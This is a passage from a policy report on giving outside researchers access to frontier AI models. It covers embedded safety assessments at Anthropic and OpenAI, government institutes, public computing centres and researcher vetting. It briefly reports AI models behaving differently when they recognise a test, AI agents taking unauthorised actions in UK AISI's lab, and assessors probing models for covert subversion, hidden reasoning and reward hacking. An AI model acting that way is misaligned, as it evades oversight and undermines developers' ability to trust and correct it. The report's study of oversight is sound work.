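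Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Privileged legal advice has little to do with how a model behaves, but the other two exclusions would hinder some of the research a tier exists to support. Interpretability researchers need basic facts about a model's architecture to understand its activations. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so records of ordinary use, many of which are customer data, are among the best evidence of how they behave otherwise. METR can assess Anthropic's risks without customer data, partly by looking at how the company uses its own models, but scientists with other questions might need it.

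Anthropic has given up the right to veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. According to UA.News, these are the same three categories that Reuters lists as off limits, so the power to redact may mostly be a safeguard in case METR sees something it wasn't supposed to. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the material. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company will not be able to silence the six evaluators. This is true of METR but not of SecureBio, which still needs permission.

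### OpenAI's first phase

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei on 12 September by promising to do the same, including giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later the company set out what it wanted assessors to test and how. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas and seven principles. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before anyone published them.

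The first agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that builds interpretability tools. OpenAI says it will give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the staff who did the work.

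Apollo has the longest stay with a published length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms and the scope that OpenAI set out. Six people will work inside the company for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
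- Strong tests and deliberate attacks on the models don't bring out subversion.
- The models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

In the first stage, Apollo gets selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. It also gets the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, access to researchers who can explain the material, and computers to run its own tests. This is close to what Apollo asked for earlier in the year, when it argued that testing a finished model could fail to detect scheming. If the pilot goes well, it will probably be the best evidence so far on whether such checks are practical. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining questions,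 and each will list what Apollo couldn't assess.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can question relevant checkpoints, read records of what the model did during training and testing, and see what the monitors flagged. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also agreed, so far only in outline, to a second METR assessment of its monitoring system. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope of METR's assessment is smaller than METR had proposed in October.

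Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, due to start in early December, to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Transluce's staff work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may use some of their own tools. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Six weeks is about 30 working days, minus holidays, which is still more than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as enough for most evaluations.

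Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee.

Goodfire's role differs from that of the other three. Its researchers will use their own software to analyse the insides of OpenAI's models during training and help fix unwanted behaviour. They will report mainly to OpenAI's staff but also publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work, and he is probably right. The work offers the public little independent checking, but it may still be valuable for safety, and it is closer than the other three arrangements to the everyday interpretability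 research that a research-only tier would host.

### Who decides what outsiders publish

Before either company announced its scheme, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. By 15 October, Anthropic had become more open, according to a person familiar with the talks. METR had proposed its own conditions the day before, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

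The companies' fear of revealing secrets has some basis. An assessor might discover that a new training technique teaches a model to hide its reasoning. The technique may be worth a great deal to a competitor, but readers can't judge the finding without knowing roughly what the technique is. Redacting it would protect the secret but also remove the evidence. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between secrets and evidence was a key sticking point.

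The agreements handle it in different ways:

| Arrangement | Limits on publishing | What the company may remove | What assessors may say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Broad summary only | Sensitive information | Nothing on their own |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Needs Anthropic's approval | Not specified | Not specified |
| METR at Anthropic | No veto on risks, incidents or practices | Narrowly defined categories | What kind of material went, and whether they agree |
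| Apollo at OpenAI | Staff remarks need confirmation | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations, and the autumn agreements allow it. METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of the five. OpenAI has much broader grounds for redaction, since nearly everything an embedded assessor sees there is non-public. It can remove the evidence behind one of Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can tell readers when a redaction has made its work harder for them to check, which is useful, but readers then have to trust Apollo.

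OpenAI also has a rule, which it calls attestation, for what employees say in conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish that unless it finds independent proof, such as a log, or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the remark. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of public reports, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over problems that nobody wrote down.

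The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, so the reason to go on site is to study the unreleased ones. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so people other than the company's managers will see them, but the public won't.

Publication delays cause less trouble than any of this. OpenAI's protocols include a period for responsible disclosure, a practice from computer security in which people who find a flaw give the owner time to fix it before announcing it. As long as the period has a fixed end, the company can't use it to suppress a finding.

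### Altman's pledge and the access OpenAI gave

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It calls the pilot a first step, and the two sides intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Apollo has been less direct, but its published terms also give it less access than an employee has. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

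OpenAI also chooses which employees may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An employee with a worry is also less likely to raise it if the assessor must first inform the employer.

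Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. A company spokesperson said that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally.

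These replies make the pilot look reasonable as a pilot, but they don't show that it meets Altman's pledge. An employee wouldn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners. But he notes that the company presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He reads this as a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better. The planned second phase with Transluce should show whether it does.

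Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what both chief executives promised, at least on paper, but it covers only one organisation and six people. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than Apollo has at OpenAI.

### Laboratories that choose their own assessors

Critics object that the companies under review pick their reviewers. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company decide much of what its assessors examine or offer each of them different terms. Even an honest assessor may be reluctant to annoy a company that decides whether to invite it back.

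METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Donors fund it instead, and in August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest. Goodfire is a harder case because, according to a report relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire refused.

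An evaluator that needs only access from a company still depends on that company, so funding alone doesn't settle whether the evaluator is independent. Better evidence is that evaluators with privileged access have published criticism, as METR and Redwood did in October when they reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. This evidence doesn't cover groups the companies never invited.

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, since both involve sitting among the staff, reading internal documents and asking awkward questions. But a bank can't choose its inspector, negotiate what the inspector may look at or end the arrangement. The law imposes these limits on banks, and AI companies haven't accepted anything equivalent.

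### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord, which commits them to independent evaluations. None of them is publicly known to have let outsiders work inside the company on terms like those at Anthropic or OpenAI. xAI has given METR access and free use of its models, but this appears to be a much smaller arrangement. So if a cap took effect soon, two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, would have practice hosting embedded outsiders, and only a few months of it.

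### If a treaty granted the access

A treaty that set up a research-only tier would have someone other than the company choose the researchers, or would at least limit the company's veto to stated grounds such as a security risk. An applicant the company rejected could appeal to an outside body, whereas Transluce's appeals end with a committee of OpenAI's own foundation. The treaty would also have to define researchers' entitlements more precisely than the EU's Code of Practice does.

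"Employee-like access" would be a poor definition of the access a treaty guarantees to outside researchers. It works now because hundreds of employees study and use these models every day. Under a research-only tier, a company's staff would need approval to run an over-cap model like everyone else, and many of those who built it would move on to other projects. The treaty would need to list what the company must provide, including tools and documentation, and require it to keep some people available who remember how the model works. Companies would have less reason to do this voluntarily for a model they could no longer sell.

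Publication rules would need the most rewriting. An over-cap model in the tier would no longer be publicly available, so a clause like Transluce's would stop researchers from publishing anything about it. A cap would also make architecture and training methods more valuable to keep secret, so companies would have more reason to ask for redactions, and governments might agree. A neutral referee could read the disputed passage and decide whether to cut it. No current agreement provides for one, and METR can only object publicly when it disagrees with Anthropic.

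Almost all of the new access goes to organisations that check a company's safety claims. A research-only tier would also have to admit people who do other work, such as the researcher who wanted to study how models keep track of variables. That researcher needs the activations of a large model and several months of computing time, and has no need to assess Anthropic's risk report. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing during a six-week pilot, but a treaty would have to specify who pays when the work goes on for years.

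## Government institutes and public computing centres as hosts

A treaty could move the work to public institutions, so that companies no longer choose the researchers. Government AI institutes already test the strongest closed models, but they have few ways of sharing that access with outside scientists. National computing centres give thousands of outside scientists time on supercomputers, which they mostly use to work on models that anyone can download.

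### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023, and it is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make anyone share a model, and that changing this would take legislation.

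Companies have still given the AI Security Institute access that the public doesn't have. The institute says Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of how the safeguards work for safeguard tests it ran jointly with its American counterpart. It also gets models with the safeguards switched off, as it did for a hacking test it reported on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test network, which simulated a company's and had three separate zones and automated protection on its computers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover a scrambled password that would give them control of the research zone. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a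 mistake in its router gave the models an easier start than the institute intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-guarded company.

The median successful run on the UK institute's test network cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, which most university departments could afford. But the network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the institute needed help from a security company and the National Cyber Security Centre. The models solved it at the first attempt, so the institute now needs a harder one. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute had also warned in July that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that the most informative ones may be expensive.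 A host doing this kind of work would therefore spend most of its money on people and preparation.

The institute's access also depends on another government. Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a company had withheld a major model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. A US official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Butcher's (2026) *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* reports that the White House restored access after 17 days, following lobbying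 by Britain's AI minister. The interruption did little lasting harm, and UK AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. However, it shows how easily the country hosting a model could close a research tier to everyone else unless a treaty forbade it.

The institute also does not learn about models as soon as they exist. According to Inc. Russia, its directors complained in a letter to the Prime Minister on 30 November that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Governments then find out late what those models can do. A research-only tier that relied on companies to volunteer their over-cap models would have the same weakness, so its rules would need a compulsory register.

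Outside academics can get funding from UK AISI more easily than access to a model. In February 2026 the institute announced funding for 60 alignment projects, and academics can also apply for jobs there. It doesn't advertise a scheme that lets university scientists run their own experiments on the unreleased models it borrows. It may not have the right to offer one, since companies lend it the models for testing. Ministers won't give a running commentary on which models the institute is testing, as one told Parliament in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

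### The US centre and the June 2026 order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's tests as focused on cyber, biological and chemical threats. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing a Forbes interview with CAISI's director, reports that CAISI has done more than 40 pre-release evaluations and has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by TNW, thinks the UK's AI Security Institute has more capacity overall.

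In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for access to "covered frontier models". A company could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the minimum in the EU's Code of Practice.

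The order would be a poor foundation for a research-only tier. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, using classified tests of hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would fall outside it. The access period comes before a model's release, but an over-cap model in the tier would never be released. The order also rules out any mandatory licence. It doesn't name CAISI, and it gives the head of NIST only a consulting role. The agencies may share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate", but the partners who get early access are there to protect critical infrastructure.

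The US government can use export controls to block researchers' access to a model, but it can't use them to make a company grant access. In June it used them to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, then lifted the ban in less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office can demand access by law. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents provided don't settle whether the company complies with the Act, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever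 is higher.

The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. An academic appointed this way could get access to a closed model, but only to answer the Commission's question about it. Someone who wanted to study how models keep track of variables could not claim access on this basis.

Two other limits of the Act would matter for a research-only tier. Its duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, so a company that withdrew a model and ran it only for approved researchers might argue that those duties no longer applied. The Act also presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP, so over-cap models such as DeepSeek-R1 would fall below that threshold.

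Other EU bodies still have to negotiate access. TNW reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, by which time Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1.

### Public supercomputers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American scheme for giving scientists free AI computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began it as a pilot in 2024 and runs it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits, which contribute computers, data and models. The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. NSF is now setting up a permanent operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center and its counterpart in Texas. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on a grant-advice site, puts the award for the centre at $35 million.

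Granted AI also estimates NAIRR's capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second. If that figure assumes the same numerical precision as the usual H100 figure of about 10^15 operations per second, NAIRR's capacity equals some 3,800 H100s. At full speed, they would perform 10^24 operations in about three days. NAIRR therefore has plenty of hardware to run an over-cap model, and a compute treaty would have to provide for monitoring it to ensure nobody trained a new one there.

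Joining the NAIRR pilot is easy. University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) lists AI safety among the pilot's focus areas for that year. Applicants need an institutional email address, graduate students can apply with a letter from their supervisor, and reviewers usually decide within a month or two. Successful projects get 12 months, with no fixed limit on the computing they may request. Under NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, projects submit two paragraphs after one month, two more after three months, and a three-page report at the end. This light supervision suits a project on crop diseases or an open model, but it would be far too light for a model that can break into company networks.

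NAIRR also requires all results to be open and publishable. Some results from research on an over-cap model would be working methods for getting round its safeguards, or design details its owner wants to keep secret. Under the call instructions, researchers who expect to make commercial discoveries must arrange terms directly with a computing provider, so the openness rule already has an exception. A research-only tier would need a similar exception for dangerous results, with a reviewer who decides what to withhold.

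The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, a track of the National AI Research Resource that explores secure environments for research on controlled data. Much of the work concerns health records, and the contributors include Palantir, whose software runs at NIH. The National Science Foundation describes the track as a way to protect data, and guarding model weights isn't among its stated purposes. Protecting data and protecting weights overlap, though, since both involve letting scientists work with material they aren't allowed to take away. A health-data enclave already has login checks and staff to review what leaves. It may lack the chips, and it would have to defend against thieves trying to steal a model's complete weights.

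Companies have contributed closed models to NAIRR as API credits, which are of little use for interpretability research. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.

Britain's equivalent, the AI Research Resource, consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, awards time through competitive calls. In the EU, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking allocates time on supercomputers in several countries after experts review proposals. Its largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s. All of these are shared scientific machines, and none of their operators offers a public service for holding a company's closed weights. Europe and Britain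 have the computing power to host an over-cap model, but they would have to build the security to protect its weights.

### Experiments inside a model without the weights

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) shows how a public host could let many people alter a model's internals without giving any of them a copy. Northeastern University developed it with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, and NSF supports it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

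The steering experiment in *AuditBench* added a set of numbers to a model's activations at layer 40. To do this on NDIF, a researcher would write a few lines of code on a laptop, specifying the layer and what to add. A program called NNsight would turn the code into an "intervention graph", which lists each operation and where in the model it belongs, and send the graph to NDIF. NDIF's computers would then run the model, do the addition at layer 40, and send back the values the researcher asked to keep. Because the graph is separate from the model, many people can share one loaded copy while each makes different changes. Sharing saves most of the cost, because a large model is expensive to keep in memory even when it is rarely used.

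By 2026 NDIF had one server with eight H200 chips and six with four A40s each, an older Nvidia chip. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1. The service can also load other open models and checkpoints on request. Researchers have used NDIF and NNsight in more than 110 published papers. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European copy that runs on RTX A6000 workstation cards and handles requests in the order they arrive.

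Anyone with a free NDIF account can already read and edit the internals of DeepSeek-R1, an over-cap model whose weights are public. NDIF has never needed to keep a model's weights secret, and its software, NNsight, reflects that. According to *eDIF*, NNsight lets researchers inspect a model's weights as well as its activations. On a closed model, someone could request the weights one layer at a time and save them. A host would have to block such requests and also limit how many activations each person took away, because Bucknall and Trager warn that activations could reveal the weights too. But the basic design fits a research-only tier better than anything else in public use, because the host can check a list of proposed operations before running it. Checking is much harder when researchers can run whatever they like on the machine.

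### Fitting a trillion-weight model into a university

Suppose a university wants to host an over-cap model with 1.05 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, the weights take up 1,050 GB. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the university needs 14 H100s (1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1, rounded up). The table repeats the calculation for other ways of storing the model and for two other chips, the GH200 with 96 GB and the H200 with 141 GB.

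| Storage | Memory | H100s | GH200s | H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a byte per weight | 525 GB | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| One byte | 1,050 GB | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Two bytes | 2,100 GB | 27 | 22 | 15 |
| Full fine-tuning, eight bytes | 8,400 GB | 105 | 88 | 60 |

The last row assumes the usual training method, which stores four two-byte numbers for every weight (the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages), or eight bytes per weight. Researchers can avoid most of this memory use by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but some studies of how training changes a model require training all the weights.

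These figures exclude working memory, which holds the text the model is processing and the activations researchers want to record. Fourteen H100s have 1,120 GB in total, which leaves only 70 GB for working memory. Suppliers usually sell H100s in servers of eight, so the university would probably buy two servers and have 230 GB to spare. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000, the chips would require a large grant, but not an unusual one for a big science department.

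Storing weights in half a byte would be cheaper. Dell, which sells the servers, claims that this cuts the memory needed for Kimi K2.6, a published model with about a trillion weights, by 75% without reducing accuracy. Even if the answers are as good, rounding the weights changes the activations slightly, so a researcher who found a pattern in the compressed copy would have to show that it also exists in the original.

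The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would put any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. The university's copy runs on two servers of eight H100s, exactly 16, so it would not be monitored. At two bytes per weight, the model would need 27 H100s and the cluster would be monitored. But an H200 has more memory than an H100 and calculates at the same speed, so a university could store the model at two bytes per weight on 15 H200s and stay under the limit. Whether a host was monitored would therefore depend on which chips it chose and how it rounded the weights, neither of which has much to do with how dangerous the model is.

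Exempting small chip clusters from registration and inspection makes sense for training, because they would take years to reach the compute cap, but running a finished model takes far less computing. A research-only tier would therefore have to attach its rules to the weights, so that anyone holding a copy of a listed model would have to register and accept inspection, even if they had only one server.

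The treaty's inspectors would first work out whether a university's chips were running existing models or training new ones. An interpretability study that uses gradients does much of the same calculation as training but doesn't change the weights, so it could look like a violation from outside. The university could declare such studies in advance or let inspectors see the intervention graphs.

Many universities wouldn't buy chips, because a national centre already has them. According to NCSA, its DeltaAI machine has 608 GH200s. They could hold 55 copies of the model at one byte per weight. DeltaAI is a single cluster far above the limit, so the inspectors would also have to check every unrelated simulation run on it. A small separate cluster for the over-cap model would be easier to guard, but it would sit idle whenever the approved researchers had nothing to run.

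### Laboratory, institute or public centre

| | AI laboratory | Government institute | Public computing centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The weights stay where they are, but a hostile state might still steal them | Can vet staff and use classified sites | Designed for sharing; would need a separate secure section |
| Independence | Owner controls access and sees every experiment | Free of the owner, but answers to one government | Academic reviewers choose projects; depends on the owner for the model |
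| Expertise | The people who built the model | Strong on testing, especially hacking and weapons | Strong on shared computing and, through NDIF, on interpretability tools |
| Cost | Chips and engineers already there, but no income from the model | High for staff and for building tests | Low for running the model, high for securing it |

Keeping a model at the laboratory has a security advantage because nobody has to move the weights, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. The laboratories still aren't safe. Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, as saying that the companies don't have security that would stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. But a university seems unlikely to do better, and a thief would need to get into only the less secure of the two. An institute could do well if it had a classified data centre, but the host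 must also contain the model itself. In August, UK AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions inside the institute's own laboratory.

Independence is a reason to prefer a government institute to a company as host. A company that runs the computers sees what every researcher tries, including test questions that a later model could learn to pass. A government institute avoids this problem, but a state may want a model that can break into networks for its own purposes. In the US, the NSA, which spies on foreign communications, decides which models the June order covers. Foreign researchers might reasonably doubt that a host with such interests would treat them equally. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could act as an honest broker because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower. The 17 days in autumn count against this, since the institute would have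 little to offer without a model.

For most models trained above the cap, the best arrangement is probably to keep the weights on the company's computers, give researchers access through an interface like NDIF's, and have someone other than the company approve projects. The company would supply chips and engineers, and the public body would pay for their use. The interface could also encrypt test questions until they run, although the company would still own the machine that decrypts them. This arrangement would let a scientist in Nairobi or Prague do an interpretability study without visiting San Francisco or holding a copy of the weights.

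Hosting by a company would fail if the company closed, was sold or wanted the chips for paying work. The rules would then have to provide for a second host ready to take the weights. A government institute with a classified site would be the safer choice for the most dangerous models, while a public computing centre with a secure section could take models only slightly above the cap.

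## Who would qualify and who would decide

If outsiders could apply to use an over-cap model, somebody would have to check them. An applicant may be dishonest or incompetent. Their organisation may be careless with secrets or unable to discipline its staff. Even an honest person at a careful organisation may have a financial stake in the findings. A research-only tier would need a separate check for each of these problems. Governments already run such checks on people who study dangerous germs, official statistics and social media.

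### Checking the person

Scientists in the United States must pass a background check before they can handle anthrax, Ebola and other dangerous germs and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by two government departments, describes the procedure in its 2024 annual report. A laboratory names everyone who will have access. The FBI then searches electronic records for disqualifications set by Congress, and the programme refuses anyone who has one. An approval lasts three years. One check can cover work at several laboratories, so visiting researchers don't need a new one.

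At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had a current approval. During that year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about one for every 230 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a disqualifying legal finding about their mental health. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded.

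The low refusal rate doesn't prove that the check works, because laboratories probably don't put forward people with a serious criminal record, and the FBI can't detect bad intentions from a clean record. But the check is cheap and its criteria are objective, so two officials with the same file should reach the same answer. A research-only tier would probably start slowly, though. The FBI had a backlog of 3,855 applications in November 2003, the programme's first year. It cut the backlog to 401 by June 2004 and was soon deciding most cases within 45 days.

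Someone can be honest and still lack the skill to work safely with sensitive material. Britain checks for this skill before it lets researchers study government records, such as data linking people's schooling to their later earnings, with names removed. Researchers must complete training and meet requirements for education and research experience. Accreditation usually takes three to five weeks. People with less experience can get provisional accreditation and work under a fully accredited member of their team. A research-only tier could do the same for doctoral students. The UK Statistics Authority publishes the names of everyone accredited in its *Public Registers*.

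Statistical offices describe their approach as the "Five Safes": safe people, safe projects, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. Accrediting researchers covers safe people, and the check on institutions covers safe settings, since these concern where the work happens.

### Checking the institution

An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax has to register with the Federal Select Agent Program. It submits details of its buildings, the germs it wants, the people who will handle them, and the work planned for each room. After inspectors visit to verify these details, the programme issues a certificate that limits the laboratory to the work it described. The laboratory normally has to renew its registration at least every three years, and inspectors may arrive unannounced in between. In 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations and carried out 196 inspections.

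Registration can take years. In 2024 the programme had 15 applications for new registrations to consider and approved seven. Twelve of the 15 were left over from earlier years, including two from 2019.

Inspecting every laboratory is reasonable for germs because each laboratory keeps its own samples. But a researcher who studies a model through an interface on the host's computers never holds the weights, so inspecting every university would be mostly wasted effort. Britain's system for controlling access to statistical data is a better pattern. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) describes a panel that accredits the secure computer systems holding the data separately from the people who use them. In its first five years, according to the Authority, the panel accredited 12 systems and more than 6,200 researchers, or over 500 researchers per system.

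A tier could likewise require thorough inspections of a few hosts and much less of the researchers' employers. Employers would still have to confirm each applicant's identity, supervise them, and discipline them for breaking the rules. Projects that produce dangerous results, such as a working method for removing a model's safeguards, would also justify inspecting the researcher's own workplace, because researchers can carry those results out of the host in a notebook or in their heads.

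### Checking interests

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, has the strictest rule on interests. It lets "vetted researchers" see data that platforms don't publish, and it applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the companies that run these services have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide many of the cases. Its *Article 40 DSA* (2025) explains the procedure.

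An applicant has to meet seven conditions:

- They belong to a research organisation.
- They are independent of commercial interests.
- They disclose who funds the research.
- They can protect the data.
- They need the data they ask for, for as long as they ask for it.
- They will study systemic risks in the EU and what the platform does to reduce them.
- They will publish the results free of charge.

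On commercial interests, declaring a conflict isn't enough. The applicant has to show that they are independent.

Under the Digital Services Act, a researcher applies to the regulator at home or to the one in the platform's country. The latter makes the final decision either way. Within 80 working days, it should either order the platform to provide the data or tell the researcher why it won't, although it can extend the deadline if it explains the delay. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its trade secrets. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, adds that mediation may follow and that the regulator can withdraw access later if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

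There are no useful figures on refusals yet. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) gave late February 2026 as the expected date of the first decisions. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May and were still assessing them. Matheson mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one application, and says the regulator had not yet ordered any platform to provide data.

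The law now applies directly to one AI company, OpenAI, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A vetted researcher could therefore, in principle, ask OpenAI for records of how Europeans use ChatGPT, which would show how its models behave outside tests. But Article 40 wouldn't cover a research-only model, because a model the public can't use wouldn't have the required 45 million users.

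### Whom companies admitted to restricted models in 2026

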